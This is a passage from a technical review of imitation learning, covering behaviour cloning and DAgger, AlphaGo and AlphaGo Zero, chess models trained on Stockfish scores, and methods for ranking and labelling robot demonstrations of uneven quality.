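
In a simulation of one of these systems, the copier's performance got worse during training even as its predictions of the expert's actions on held-out data improved. Random steering did better than every learned policy. The system is a worst case, designed to be hard, and errors did not grow this way in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. Still, the result shows that a low prediction error on recorded driving does not guarantee good driving.

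Better data can prevent the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors grow only to a limited extent under plain behaviour cloning if the expert keeps the system stable and the recorded situations are spread out enough around the usual path. ALVINN's shifted images provided roughly this kind of spread. In the lane example, a few labels from off-centre positions would show the copier how the expert corrects.

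*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gets a similar effect by adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the expert has to recover from small disturbances. Its analysis indicates that the repeated expert labelling used in DAgger is unnecessary in this setting. That would remove much of the labeller's burden, although someone still has to drive the car while the noise disturbs it.

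Another remedy is action chunking, in which a policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without taking new observations in between. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors in their simulated system did not grow exponentially when policies acted in chunks of four or eight actions. The researchers attribute this to the system's stability, which damps errors while the policy is not reacting to them.

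The reason chunking helps real robots is less clear. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues tested one popular explanation, that chunks help by reducing the number of separate decisions. They used 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that made a new decision at every step, but from an observation several steps old, did as well as chunking or better, so the reduced number of decisions was not the reason chunking helped.

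They found that relying on older observations reduces the growth of errors and fits human behaviour better. People's actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier. On some other tasks, this was only part of the explanation. A chunking policy learns to predict actions from observations of many ages, and Lazzati and colleagues found that this makes it behave like a group of policies whose errors partly cancel.

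### Experts who slip

Human drivers also make mistakes, and Pomerleau allowed for this by replacing some of ALVINN's images at random. Sriraman and colleagues studied an expert who usually acts correctly but with probability η takes an action from some other distribution. The goal is for the learner to do as well as the expert would without these mistakes.

In the worst case, the number of recorded episodes this requires grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−T. With a 5% slip rate and 100 steps, only 0.6% of episodes contain no slip, and the learner needs roughly 170 times as much data as it would for a one-off decision. For 200 steps the factor is about 28,500. If the learner can act for itself and ask the same unreliable expert what to do in each situation it reaches, the data needed grows only with about the square of the number of steps, because a slip then spoils one label without changing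 where the episode goes next.

Sriraman and colleagues supported this with experiments on language models. In one test, the model added 31 numbers step by step, and the expert was wrong 20% of the time. Learning from the expert's answers to the model's own attempts worked much better than copying recorded solutions. When the expert made no errors, the two approaches worked about equally well. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies DAgger itself to language models, with a stronger model supplying the labels so that no person has to review the learner's attempts.

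### Imitation and reinforcement learning in traffic

Recorded driving is now plentiful, but it contains few near-collisions, where mistakes do the most harm. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained driving policies on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving data. Policies trained by imitation alone did well in easy situations that the recordings covered thoroughly. Adding reinforcement learning with a simple reward reduced failures in the most difficult situations by more than 38%.

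*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving policy without any human driving. The policy learned from rewards while it controlled simulated vehicles that shared the road, over a total of 1.6 billion kilometres. It achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks, including tests on recorded real-world scenes, and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. The training distance was about three billion times what a person drove to train ALVINN, though the task was far harder than following one empty road. Training on this scale is practical only in a simulator, because a policy that learns from rewards has to crash many times before it learns to avoid crashing.

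## Go and chess with human moves and with moves labelled by search

Tesauro thought dice had made backgammon easier to learn, and Go has no dice. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A typical turn offers about 200 legal moves, and even beginners sometimes look 60 moves ahead, so the search methods that worked in chess and checkers did not work in Go. In the early 1990s, Go programs relied on hand-written knowledge and played barely better than a human beginner.

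In 1993, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski turned to TD learning in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* because supervised networks faced a "scarcity of hand-labelled training data". Unlabelled game records were plentiful, and TD learning can use any legal game. In a later version, *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods* (2001), Schraudolph and colleagues estimated that about 500,000 games between professionals and serious amateurs were available in machine-readable form.

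Their first network followed Tesauro's design and played against itself on a small 9 by 9 board. It needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat Wally, a weak free program. Go stones mostly stay where players put them, so the final board shows who owns each point. Their new network used this to predict the fate of all 81 points instead of one overall score. When it lost a corner, it could correct its predictions for that corner. Its design also took account of the board's geometry. It narrowly beat Wally after 3,000 games of self-play. A version that trained against other programs beat a commercial one, The Many Faces of Go, after the same number of games, though only at skill level 2–3 out of 20.

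The game records contributed little to this success. People usually stop a game of Go once they agree on the winner, before a program can tell who owns each point, and few people other than beginners play on a 9 by 9 board. But the records did contain a label for every position, which was the move the player had chosen. Samuel had used such labels in checkers.

### AlphaGo and 29.4 million human moves

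*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind that learned first from recorded moves. The data set had 29.4 million positions from 160,000 online games between strong players, ranked 6 to 9 dan. Nobody had to label the positions by hand, because the game records already showed which moves the players chose. A 13-layer network trained for three weeks to predict those moves and got 57.0% right on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best previous result.

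This network had an Elo rating of 1517 in DeepMind's tournament when it chose moves without looking ahead. On this scale, a player rated 230 points higher wins about 79% of games. Pachi, a search program with an online rank of 2 dan, was rated 1298, and Crazy Stone, ranked 6 dan, was rated 1929. The network was therefore probably weaker than all the players it learned to copy.

DeepMind then improved a copy of the network with REINFORCE. The copy played against its own earlier versions, and every move counted as +1 in a win and −1 in a loss. After one day and 1.28 million games, it won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without using search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, whereas the best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11%. Giving every move in a game the same credit was enough to produce a large improvement. Starting from human moves probably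 helped, because both sides already played sensibly and one better move could decide a game.

The human records were much less useful for learning the value of positions. They contained 29.4 million moves but only 160,000 results, and successive positions from one game differ by a single stone and share the same result. A network trained to predict the winner memorized the games, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues replaced these data with 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. A network trained on those positions had an error of 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new positions.

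AlphaGo's Monte Carlo tree search uses one network to suggest moves and the value network to help evaluate the positions they lead to. Each simulation follows promising moves from the current position to a new one, estimates who will win from there, and adds that estimate to the running average of every move along the path. After the simulations, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

The network trained on human moves worked better for suggesting moves than the stronger copy trained further by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people choose a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Without the network trained on human moves, AlphaGo's rating dropped from 2890 to 2077. The full program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner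 of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

### AlphaGo Zero and labels from search

The next version did without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero (2017), which started with random weights and knew only the rules. For each position, one network produced a probability p for every move and an estimate v of the result. The program then ran 1,600 simulations from that position, at each step choosing the move with the highest

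Q(s,a) + C × P(s,a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average estimate found so far after the move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and C is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high P that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N grows.

The visit counts then became the label. In the simplest setting, the target probability π for each move is its share of the visits. The network trained on these targets by ordinary supervised learning, and on the winner of the game, z (+1 or −1), by reducing

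(z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a

plus a small penalty on large weights. Suppose that the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the search visits them 320, 160 and 1,120 times. The targets are then 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Training pushes the network's raw scores for the moves in proportion to the differences, −0.4, −0.2 and +0.6. Each position therefore provides a separate correction for every move, whereas REINFORCE gives every move in the game the same credit.

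The labels were usually much better than the network's own choices because the search had looked ahead. Samuel's backed-up scores had the same advantage. A network trained on the labels made the next search stronger, and that search produced better labels. The final result of each game kept the process tied to actual wins. A new network took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games. Researchers have since used a related method to label steps in mathematics automatically. In Go, the method depends on exact knowledge of the rules, which lets the program simulate the consequences of any move.

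AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. At 150 moves per game, that is about 735 million labelled positions, 25 times as many as in the human data set. Each search took about 0.4 seconds, so running them one after another would have taken more than nine years. AlphaGo Zero then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

### Better at predicting people, worse at winning

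Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the human games and compared it with the self-taught network on professional games that neither had trained on. The network trained on human moves predicted 54.3% of the professionals' moves, and the self-taught one predicted 49.0%. Yet within its first 24 hours of training, the self-taught network beat the human-trained one. Tesauro had found the same in backgammon.

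The self-taught network was also better at predicting who would win the professional games, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207 for the human-trained network. (These figures come from the paper's results table, though a sentence in its text says the human-trained network did better.) A larger self-taught network, trained for 40 days, still predicted only 51.3% of professional moves. By then AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5185, more than 1,400 points above the version that beat Lee Sedol.

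The comparison does not isolate the quality of the labels, because self-play also produced far more of them. It also does not show that starting from human moves limits a program that later learns from its own games. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human data, and it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. It lost to the larger AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, but it also used hand-made features and an older way of evaluating positions, so starting from human data may not be why it lost.

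### Fifteen billion scores from a chess engine

In chess, researchers have labelled decisions by the billion. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. They had Stockfish 16, a free chess program that searches ahead, score every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores for about 530 million positions. Each score was Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after the move, computed from its evaluation in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn):

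win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn gives about 59%. Tesauro had given up this form of labelling because it took too much work.

Stockfish took 50 milliseconds for each score, or 8,864 days of computing in total. The scores were independent, so 1,000 machines could have finished in about nine days. A person scoring one move every ten seconds without a break would have needed about 4,800 years.

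The labels took little work to produce because programmers had already spent years improving Stockfish, and its evaluation network had learned from the scores of an earlier version that used human chess knowledge. The rules of chess also let Stockfish search from any position without playing a real game. Labelling on this scale is therefore practical when a good automatic labeller exists, but the computing used for labelling doesn't include the work of creating the labeller.

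Ruoss and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. The network estimated the score of each legal move and played the one with the highest estimate, with no search. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The gap may exist because people resigned lost games that programs played on, because the two groups' ratings aren't comparable, or because programs punished its tactical mistakes more severely. The next table gives ratings from a separate tournament between programs.

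| Player | Source of training | Searches during play | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value network | Self-play | No | 1992 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | Stockfish's scores | No | 2299 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network | Self-play | No | 2418 |
| AlphaZero | Self-play | Yes | 2470 |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | Mainly earlier Stockfish scores | Yes | 2711 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Self-play | Yes | 2858 |

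AlphaZero is DeepMind's version of AlphaGo Zero for other games, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on it. Without search, the network trained on labels beat AlphaZero's network but not Leela's. The networks differ in design and in how much of the game's history they receive, so the table doesn't show which training signal is better. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a report on Leela's newer networks, also points out that Ruoss and colleagues aimed to reproduce a search algorithm rather than to build the strongest player.

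In a smaller experiment, Ruoss and colleagues compared training on scores with behaviour cloning of Stockfish's best move. The network trained on scores solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles, and the one trained on best moves solved 65.7%. Most of the gap seems to come from the amount of data, because each position had about 29 scores but only one best move. The gap largely disappeared when both networks were trained on the same number of labels.

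The scores also had a weakness in won positions, where Stockfish's label was 100% whether a move forced checkmate in three moves or in five. The network could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and eventually draw or lose. The label was correct for a player who would finish the game as Stockfish would, but this network carried no plan from one move to the next. Ruoss and colleagues fixed the problem by having Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%.

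*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trains a network on labels from the chess engine Stockfish 17 to choose moves in any arrangement of pieces, including ones unlike those in normal games. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes a small language model, Qwen3-4B, that was trained on chess puzzles and then rewarded only when its move matched Stockfish's best move. Such a label can reward a single decision, so training doesn't have to wait for the end of a game. Training still has to determine which parts of the model's written reasoning led to the right move.

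The same review covers *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), which aims to transfer expert-level knowledge to small language models. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) treats an engine's evaluations and best lines of play as effectively correct if the engine has searched long enough. Its model, QUEEN, plays much stronger chess than earlier models of this kind and explains moves better as a result.

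### Whether an imitator can beat its expert

In KDnuggets' *Interview with Rich Sutton, the Father of Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton said that training on a human expert's moves "would limit the skill of the learned system to that of the human expert". The AlphaGo Zero paper says only that expert data may impose a ceiling on performance.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this directly. They trained language models on chess games between people on Lichess, leaving out all players above a chosen rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. These models had no engine labels, reward or search, so Sutton's claim is false as a general rule.

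A model trained to imitate players can outplay them if they make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of five bad moves, 12% of the time each. A model that reproduces these frequencies also finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always plays the most common move finds it every time. Zhang and colleagues got this effect by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks its less likely outputs.

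Zhang and colleagues proved that in their setting a model that exactly reproduces the players' mixture of moves can't beat the best player, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. Sampling at low temperature turns the mixture into something close to a majority vote, which fails when the most common move is a mistake. If 50% of players choose the same bad move and 40% choose the best one, the model nearly always plays the bad move. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in its data.

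Voting helps less when all the labels come from one strong and consistent source. Ruoss and colleagues' network was rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its data, and they thought their method was unlikely to do much better than its labeller. The network still played at grandmaster level against people, although its training positions came from ordinary online games. Using Stockfish as the labeller had raised the limit on the network's play far above the skill of the players in those games. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) draws a similar contrast between language models that learn which moves are likely and networks that learn from engine scores which moves are good.

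This limit doesn't matter for many purposes. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that the aim is usually not to beat the expert, and that a learned policy may handle much larger problems than the expert could in practice.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes three ways an imitator can outperform its sources. It can average out their errors, use each expert's knowledge where that expert is strong, or combine knowledge from several experts to answer new questions. Its framework does not cover the discovery of skills that none of the sources had. AlphaGo Zero made such discoveries during self-play. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations new to Go. Yet it was slow to learn ladders, long chains of forced captures that people learn in their first lessons.

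## Robot demonstrations of uneven quality and the need to rank them

Behaviour cloning copies mistakes as faithfully as good actions. Suppose people operate a robot arm by remote control, and in 30 of 100 recordings they knock a cup over before picking it up. A policy that fits these recordings perfectly will also knock the cup over 30% of the time. Always choosing the most common action, as in the chess experiments, removes only the rarer mistakes.

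Developers of board-game programs could keep many bad moves out of their training data by leaving out the losers' moves or using only games between highly ranked players. Robot-arm operators have no official ranks, and a clumsy attempt can still succeed, so someone has to grade the demonstrations or a program has to infer the grades from results.

### Six operators in three grades

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a study known as robomimic, measured how much a demonstration's grade matters. It covers five simulated tasks, from lifting a cube to assembling a small frame and hanging a wrench on it. The comparison by skill used two tasks of medium difficulty, Can and Square. In Can, the arm moves a drinks can from a large bin to a small one. In Square, it picks up a square nut and fits it over a rod.

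Six operators recorded 50 demonstrations each. The researchers graded two operators as better, two as okay and two as worse, based on the operators' experience. They did not grade individual demonstrations, though the worse operators' recordings were longer on average. Plain behaviour cloning chose each action from the current observation alone. A second version used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier observations.

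| Training data | Can, plain | Can, with memory | Square, plain | Square, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 worse | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 okay | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 better | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 worse + 100 okay | 74.7% | 98.7% | 28.7% | 55.3% |
| 100 worse + 100 better | 76.0% | 100% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| 100 okay + 100 better | 90.7% | 100% | 56.7% | 74.0% |

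Adding the worse operators' demonstrations to the better operators' doubled the data but made plain cloning less successful on both tasks. On Square, its success rate fell from 58.7% to 46.7%, but the rate for the network with memory rose from 66.0% to 73.3%, so a poor demonstration can still be worth keeping. Quality mattered for that network too, since it reached 84.0% on Square with 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator but only 78.0% with the 300 from all six operators.

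These figures are somewhat inflated because Mandlekar and colleagues tested many saved versions of each policy and reported the best. When they picked the version that best predicted held-out actions, or the last one saved, success was between 10% and 100% lower. They had no reliable way to tell which version was best without trying them on the task.

Reinforcement learning from recorded data uses rewards, so in principle it should be able to separate good decisions from bad ones. Mandlekar and colleagues tried two such methods, BCQ and CQL, which learn estimates of Q from a fixed set of episodes. With data from the better operators on Square, BCQ succeeded 32.0% of the time and CQL 0.7%. The researchers then made the problem as easy as they could by having one operator record two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one that put the can in the bin and one that threw it outside.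 Even with correct labels for success and failure, BCQ succeeded 44.7% of the time and CQL 6.0%, while plain cloning, which ignored the labels, succeeded 64.0% of the time. BCQ had beaten cloning on machine-generated episodes, so the trouble seems to lie in learning values from human recordings.

### Cloning the best episodes, or asking for them

A simpler way to use results is to rank whole episodes and clone only the best ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) called this percentile behaviour cloning in *Decision Transformer*. They sorted episodes by return and trained on only the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the recorded steps.

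Chen and colleagues compared it with a method that keeps all the data and conditions the policy on the return. At each step of a recorded episode, their network receives the total reward still to come, along with recent situations and actions, and learns to predict the next action. After training, the user asks for a high return, and the program subtracts each reward from that target as the reward arrives. They illustrate this with random walks on a graph, where every step earns a reward of −1 until the walk reaches its goal. Most of the walks wander, but some take a short route from some point onward. Asking for the highest possible return at each point produces the shortest path, even though the data include no expert demonstrations.

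The next table shows some of their results. On the robot tasks, a score of 100 matches the performance of an expert policy. On the Atari games, 100 matches a professional player and 0 matches random play.

| Data | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All | Return-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, from one mediocre policy | 65.9 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 63.9 | 67.6 |
| Hopper, from a policy as it learned | 70.6 | 58.6 | 31.0 | 27.6 | 82.7 |
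| Average of eight robot data sets | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 | 56.1 |
| Breakout (Atari) | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 | 267.5 |
| Pong (Atari) | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 106.1 |

For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, selecting episodes hardly helped when all the data came from one policy, because the episodes were much alike. It raised the score from 27.6 to 70.6 when the data included everything a program had done while learning. But on the Atari games, throwing away 90% of the data hurt performance a lot. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data, 500,000 steps per game. Some of the robot datasets were even smaller, but the Atari policies also had to learn to interpret screen images, which probably takes more examples.

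Nobody can tell in advance which percentage to keep. Chen and colleagues had to test the policies on the task to find out, so they do not consider percentile cloning a realistic method. Conditioning on the return avoids the choice and did about as well on average as cloning with the best percentage. It depended heavily on memory. Without earlier steps as input, its Breakout score dropped from 267.5 to 73.9. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent steps help the network identify which policy produced the actions. That could also explain why memory made the worse operators' demonstrations useful in robomimic.

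### A reward learned from a ranking

Both methods need a numerical return for every episode, which is easy to get in a video game but not for tidying a kitchen. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used only the order of the episodes. Their method, T-REX, trains a network to give each observation a reward. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of these rewards over two episodes, the network's predicted probability that the second is the better one is

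exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With sums of 2 and 3, the episode with the higher sum has a 0.73 probability of being ranked higher. Training adjusts the rewards so that the higher-ranked episode usually gets the higher sum. Tesauro had similarly trained his backgammon networks on pairs of moves, but here each comparison covers many decisions, and the network has to find what the better episodes have in common.

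For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 12 episodes from a program at different stages of its training and ranked them by score. Twelve episodes make only 66 pairs, so for most games they cut out about 6,000 pairs of snippets and assumed that the snippet from the higher-ranked episode was better. This assumption is often wrong for individual pairs, but it gave the network learning the reward far more examples. A new program then trained by reinforcement learning for 50 million frames on the learned reward, without access to the real score.

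T-REX beat the best of the 12 demonstrations in seven of the eight games. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration and 13 for a method that cloned the demonstrations. T-REX could do this because the ranking showed in which direction performance improved, and the program could continue that way past the best demonstration.

The learned reward sometimes led the program in the wrong direction. In Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235, the program scored nothing. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won. The program got its huge score in Q*bert by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations. The learned reward predicted real scores poorly in that game, so some of this success may have been luck.

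Brown and colleagues also paid people online to compare videos of the same episodes, collecting six judgements for each pair, or about 400 per game. Depending on the game, between 63% and 88% of the resulting comparisons agreed with the real scores. Even so, the program outperformed the demonstrations in five of the eight games. The method therefore needed few human judgements and tolerated many errors in them. However, it also needed 50 million frames of trial and error, which are easy to run in a video game but far too many for a robot arm.

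### The lucky gamble

Ranking episodes by their results goes wrong when the results depend on chance. Suppose an episode consists of one decision. A safe action always returns 5. A gamble returns 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, averaging 3. In 1,000 recorded episodes, the demonstrator takes each action 500 times. About 150 of the gambles win, and they are the only episodes with a return above 8. A policy cloned from those episodes always gambles and averages 3. A policy cloned from all 1,000 episodes would gamble half the time and average 4.

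More data doesn't help, because a million episodes would contain the same proportions. Conditioning on the return has the same defect. If the user asks for 10, the policy gambles every time. Asking for 5 would produce the safe action, but the user would already have to know that 5 is the best average possible.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) proved in *You Can't Count on Luck* that the policy reliably achieves the requested outcome exactly when that outcome carries no information about the environment's chance events beyond what the actions already provide. A return of 10 fails this condition because the gamble paid off in every episode that earned 10, but it pays off only three times in ten overall.

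The proposed remedy, ESPER, sorts episodes into groups and replaces each episode's return with its group's average. One network assigns the groups, and another predicts what the environment will do next. Training penalizes the first network if knowing the group makes that prediction easier. Winning and losing gambles then end up in the same group, with an average return of 3, and the safe episodes form another, with an average of 5. Asking for the highest average now produces the safe action. On the board game Connect Four, against an opponent that played partly at random, ESPER scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary return-conditioned network. On the number puzzle 2048, the scores were 0.81 and 0.57.

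Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, put a bound on the damage. Let ε be the largest chance, at any step, that the environment departs from its usual response to an action. Let α be the smallest share of recorded episodes, from any starting situation, that earned the requested return. With unlimited data and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, they proved that

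requested return − achieved return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) T²

If outcomes don't depend on chance, ε is 0 and the policy achieves the result the user asked for, provided that some recorded episodes achieved it. Even a little randomness can greatly reduce performance when good decisions are rare in the data. In one of their examples, with numbers added, a good action wins 99% of the time and a bad one wins 1% of the time, but the demonstrator chose the good action in only 1% of episodes. Out of 10,000 episodes, each action accounts for 99 wins. A policy that imitates the winning episodes therefore picks the good action half the time and wins about 50% of its games. Always picking the good action would win 99%.

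Long episodes cause trouble even when outcomes don't depend on chance. If a demonstrator makes 20 separate choices and gets each one right half the time, only about one episode in a million has all 20 right. The best tenth of episodes average about 14 right choices, and so does a policy that makes each choice as often as those episodes do. This improves on the demonstrator's average of 10, but the top episodes still contain about six mistakes each, and cloning copies those mistakes along with the right choices. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a worse case, in which learning to do better than the demonstrator takes on the order of 10^(T/2) episodes.

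They also showed that return conditioning can't in general join the good first half of one episode to the good second half of another. Methods based on learned values can, and these did better on most of the benchmark data they tested, especially in mazes where no single recording contained a good route. Return conditioning did better on a set of only 25 human demonstrations of decent quality, so the better choice depends on the recordings as well as the task.

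### A label for each decision

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, ranked decisions instead of episodes. Their model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for two robot arms. The training method, RECAP, starts from a model trained on demonstrations and lets it attempt the task. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.

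A second network, the value function, learns from these results. Each step costs 1, success ends the episode at no further cost, and failure adds a large penalty. The value of a situation in an episode that will succeed is therefore minus the number of steps left. The network learns this as a Monte Carlo estimate. The advantage of an action is then

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(N steps later) − V(now)

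Suppose the network predicts that 1,000 steps remain when a robot starts to fold a sleeve, and that 900 remain 50 steps later. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50, because the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot had crumpled the shirt and the prediction had risen to 1,100, the advantage would have been −150. A successful episode can contain both kinds of action, and this method distinguishes them.

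Amin and colleagues set a separate advantage threshold for each task. The program compares each action's advantage with the threshold and adds the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input. The model then trains on all the data by supervised learning, so it also learns what bad actions look like. In use, it always receives the positive label. Like return conditioning, this method conditions the policy on good behaviour, but it labels each action using only what happened soon afterwards.

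Chance can still distort the label, because the program estimates each advantage from a single recorded run. In the gambling example, the starting value is 4, so a win has an advantage of +6, the safe action +1 and a loss −4. With a threshold of zero, the positive examples are the 500 safe actions and the 150 winning gambles. A policy that imitates them averages about 4.5, compared with 4 for copying everything and 3 for copying only the highest returns. Repeating the process with data from the new policy raises the average to about 4.8. But a threshold above 1 would keep only the winning gambles and lower the average to 3. In a long task, though, only luck in the next N steps affects the label directly.

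Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. As in DAgger, they supply expert actions for situations the policy reaches through its mistakes. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the expert always corrects well. They add that taking over is disruptive, that even experts do it unevenly, and that corrections do little for finer qualities such as speed. They use corrections mainly to remove large mistakes and leave the details to the robot's own practice.

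The tasks were folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso with a professional machine. Compared with the same model after training on demonstrations, practice on the robots more than doubled successful completions per hour for espresso and the harder laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success exceeded 90% on every task except the harder laundry task. For folding T-shirts and shorts, success was already near its maximum after demonstrations, and practice mostly made the robot faster.

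These gains required hundreds of attempts per round. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds without any corrections, and completions per hour rose by 50%. For boxes, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. The completion rate fell after the first round but had doubled after the second. In another test, the robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing the wrong way. Two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97%, again without corrections or new demonstrations.

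Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same laundry data with two standard alternatives: a policy-gradient method, and a form of imitation that gives more weight to actions with a higher advantage and so largely ignores the bad ones. The policies trained with either alternative completed far fewer items per hour. The comparison covers only one task, but like the Atari results, it suggests that bad data are worth keeping if they are labelled.

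### Later methods for robots and their data

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a general model that matches specialized models on a wide range of dexterous tasks. According to ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with Untrained Skills*, the model's input can include notes on the speed and quality of execution. Developers can therefore combine recordings of different quality, including the robot's own attempts, without treating them as equally good.

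*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) went back to labelling whole episodes, with up to 96 robots practising at once. After initial training on demonstrations and corrections, operators only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. When a robot failed, the program took about three seconds of recording from just before the end and searched successful episodes for the ten most similar moments. The policy then trained more often on what the robots had done at those moments, and never imitated actions from failed attempts. On packaging phones, failures fell from 25 in 120 trials to 2. Although a pass or fail mark cannot identify the bad decision, the search focuses training on the part of the task where the trouble probably began.

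Another approach is to create difficult situations on purpose. *RePO-VLA* (2026) makes objects slip or shifts them out of place and records how to recover. It was compared with part of RECAP under equal budgets for recovery data, but the comparison did not establish that either was better. *WCM* (2026) trains the policy as RECAP does but uses a different value model. It relies on recorded data because real attempts are slow to collect and can damage the robot.

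Other researchers try to remove bad demonstrations before training. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) describes such curation as still largely manual and expensive. Its method uses influence functions, which estimate how the trained policy would change if a given example counted for more or less. It scores every recorded action this way, combines the scores within each demonstration and keeps the demonstrations that score best. This improved success by up to 23.2% on robomimic's simulated tasks and up to 30.0% on real robots, compared with methods that look only at the recorded situations and actions.

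*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) deals with robots that learn from ordinary users, such as an older person teaching a robot arm to open a microwave. On robomimic's Can and Square data, its automatic ranking of demonstrations came closer to an ideal ordering than two earlier methods.

No single standard of quality seems to fit every task. In three experiments on a real arm, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) found that removing the less skilful demonstrations helped in one task, and removing those that used a sliding technique helped in another. In the third, the harmful demonstrations contained coincidences that a policy could wrongly learn as the reason for an action. An expert who graded those demonstrations on skill alone could easily have approved them. *TUCO* (2026) lists many other criteria in current use, including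 progress on the task, smoothness of motion and variety.

### Half a million hours of demonstrations

Some developers have focused on collecting more data. Amin and colleagues started from tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* describes a model trained on half a million hours of real-world data, equivalent to about 250 people working full time for a year. That is roughly 18 times the labour it would have taken to record as much human backgammon as Tesauro's program played against itself. Data collection on this scale is hard to reconcile with the general claim that recording human decisions is impractical.

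The recordings became cheaper because people no longer had to operate a robot to make them. According to Trendflows' *The 99% Line*, people wore pincer-like devices on their hands while they did ordinary tasks, and the collection grew from about 270,000 hours in November 2025 to more than 500,000 by the release of GEN-1. People are likely to be more skilful with a device on their own hand than with a robot arm they control remotely, which should mean fewer poor demonstrations.

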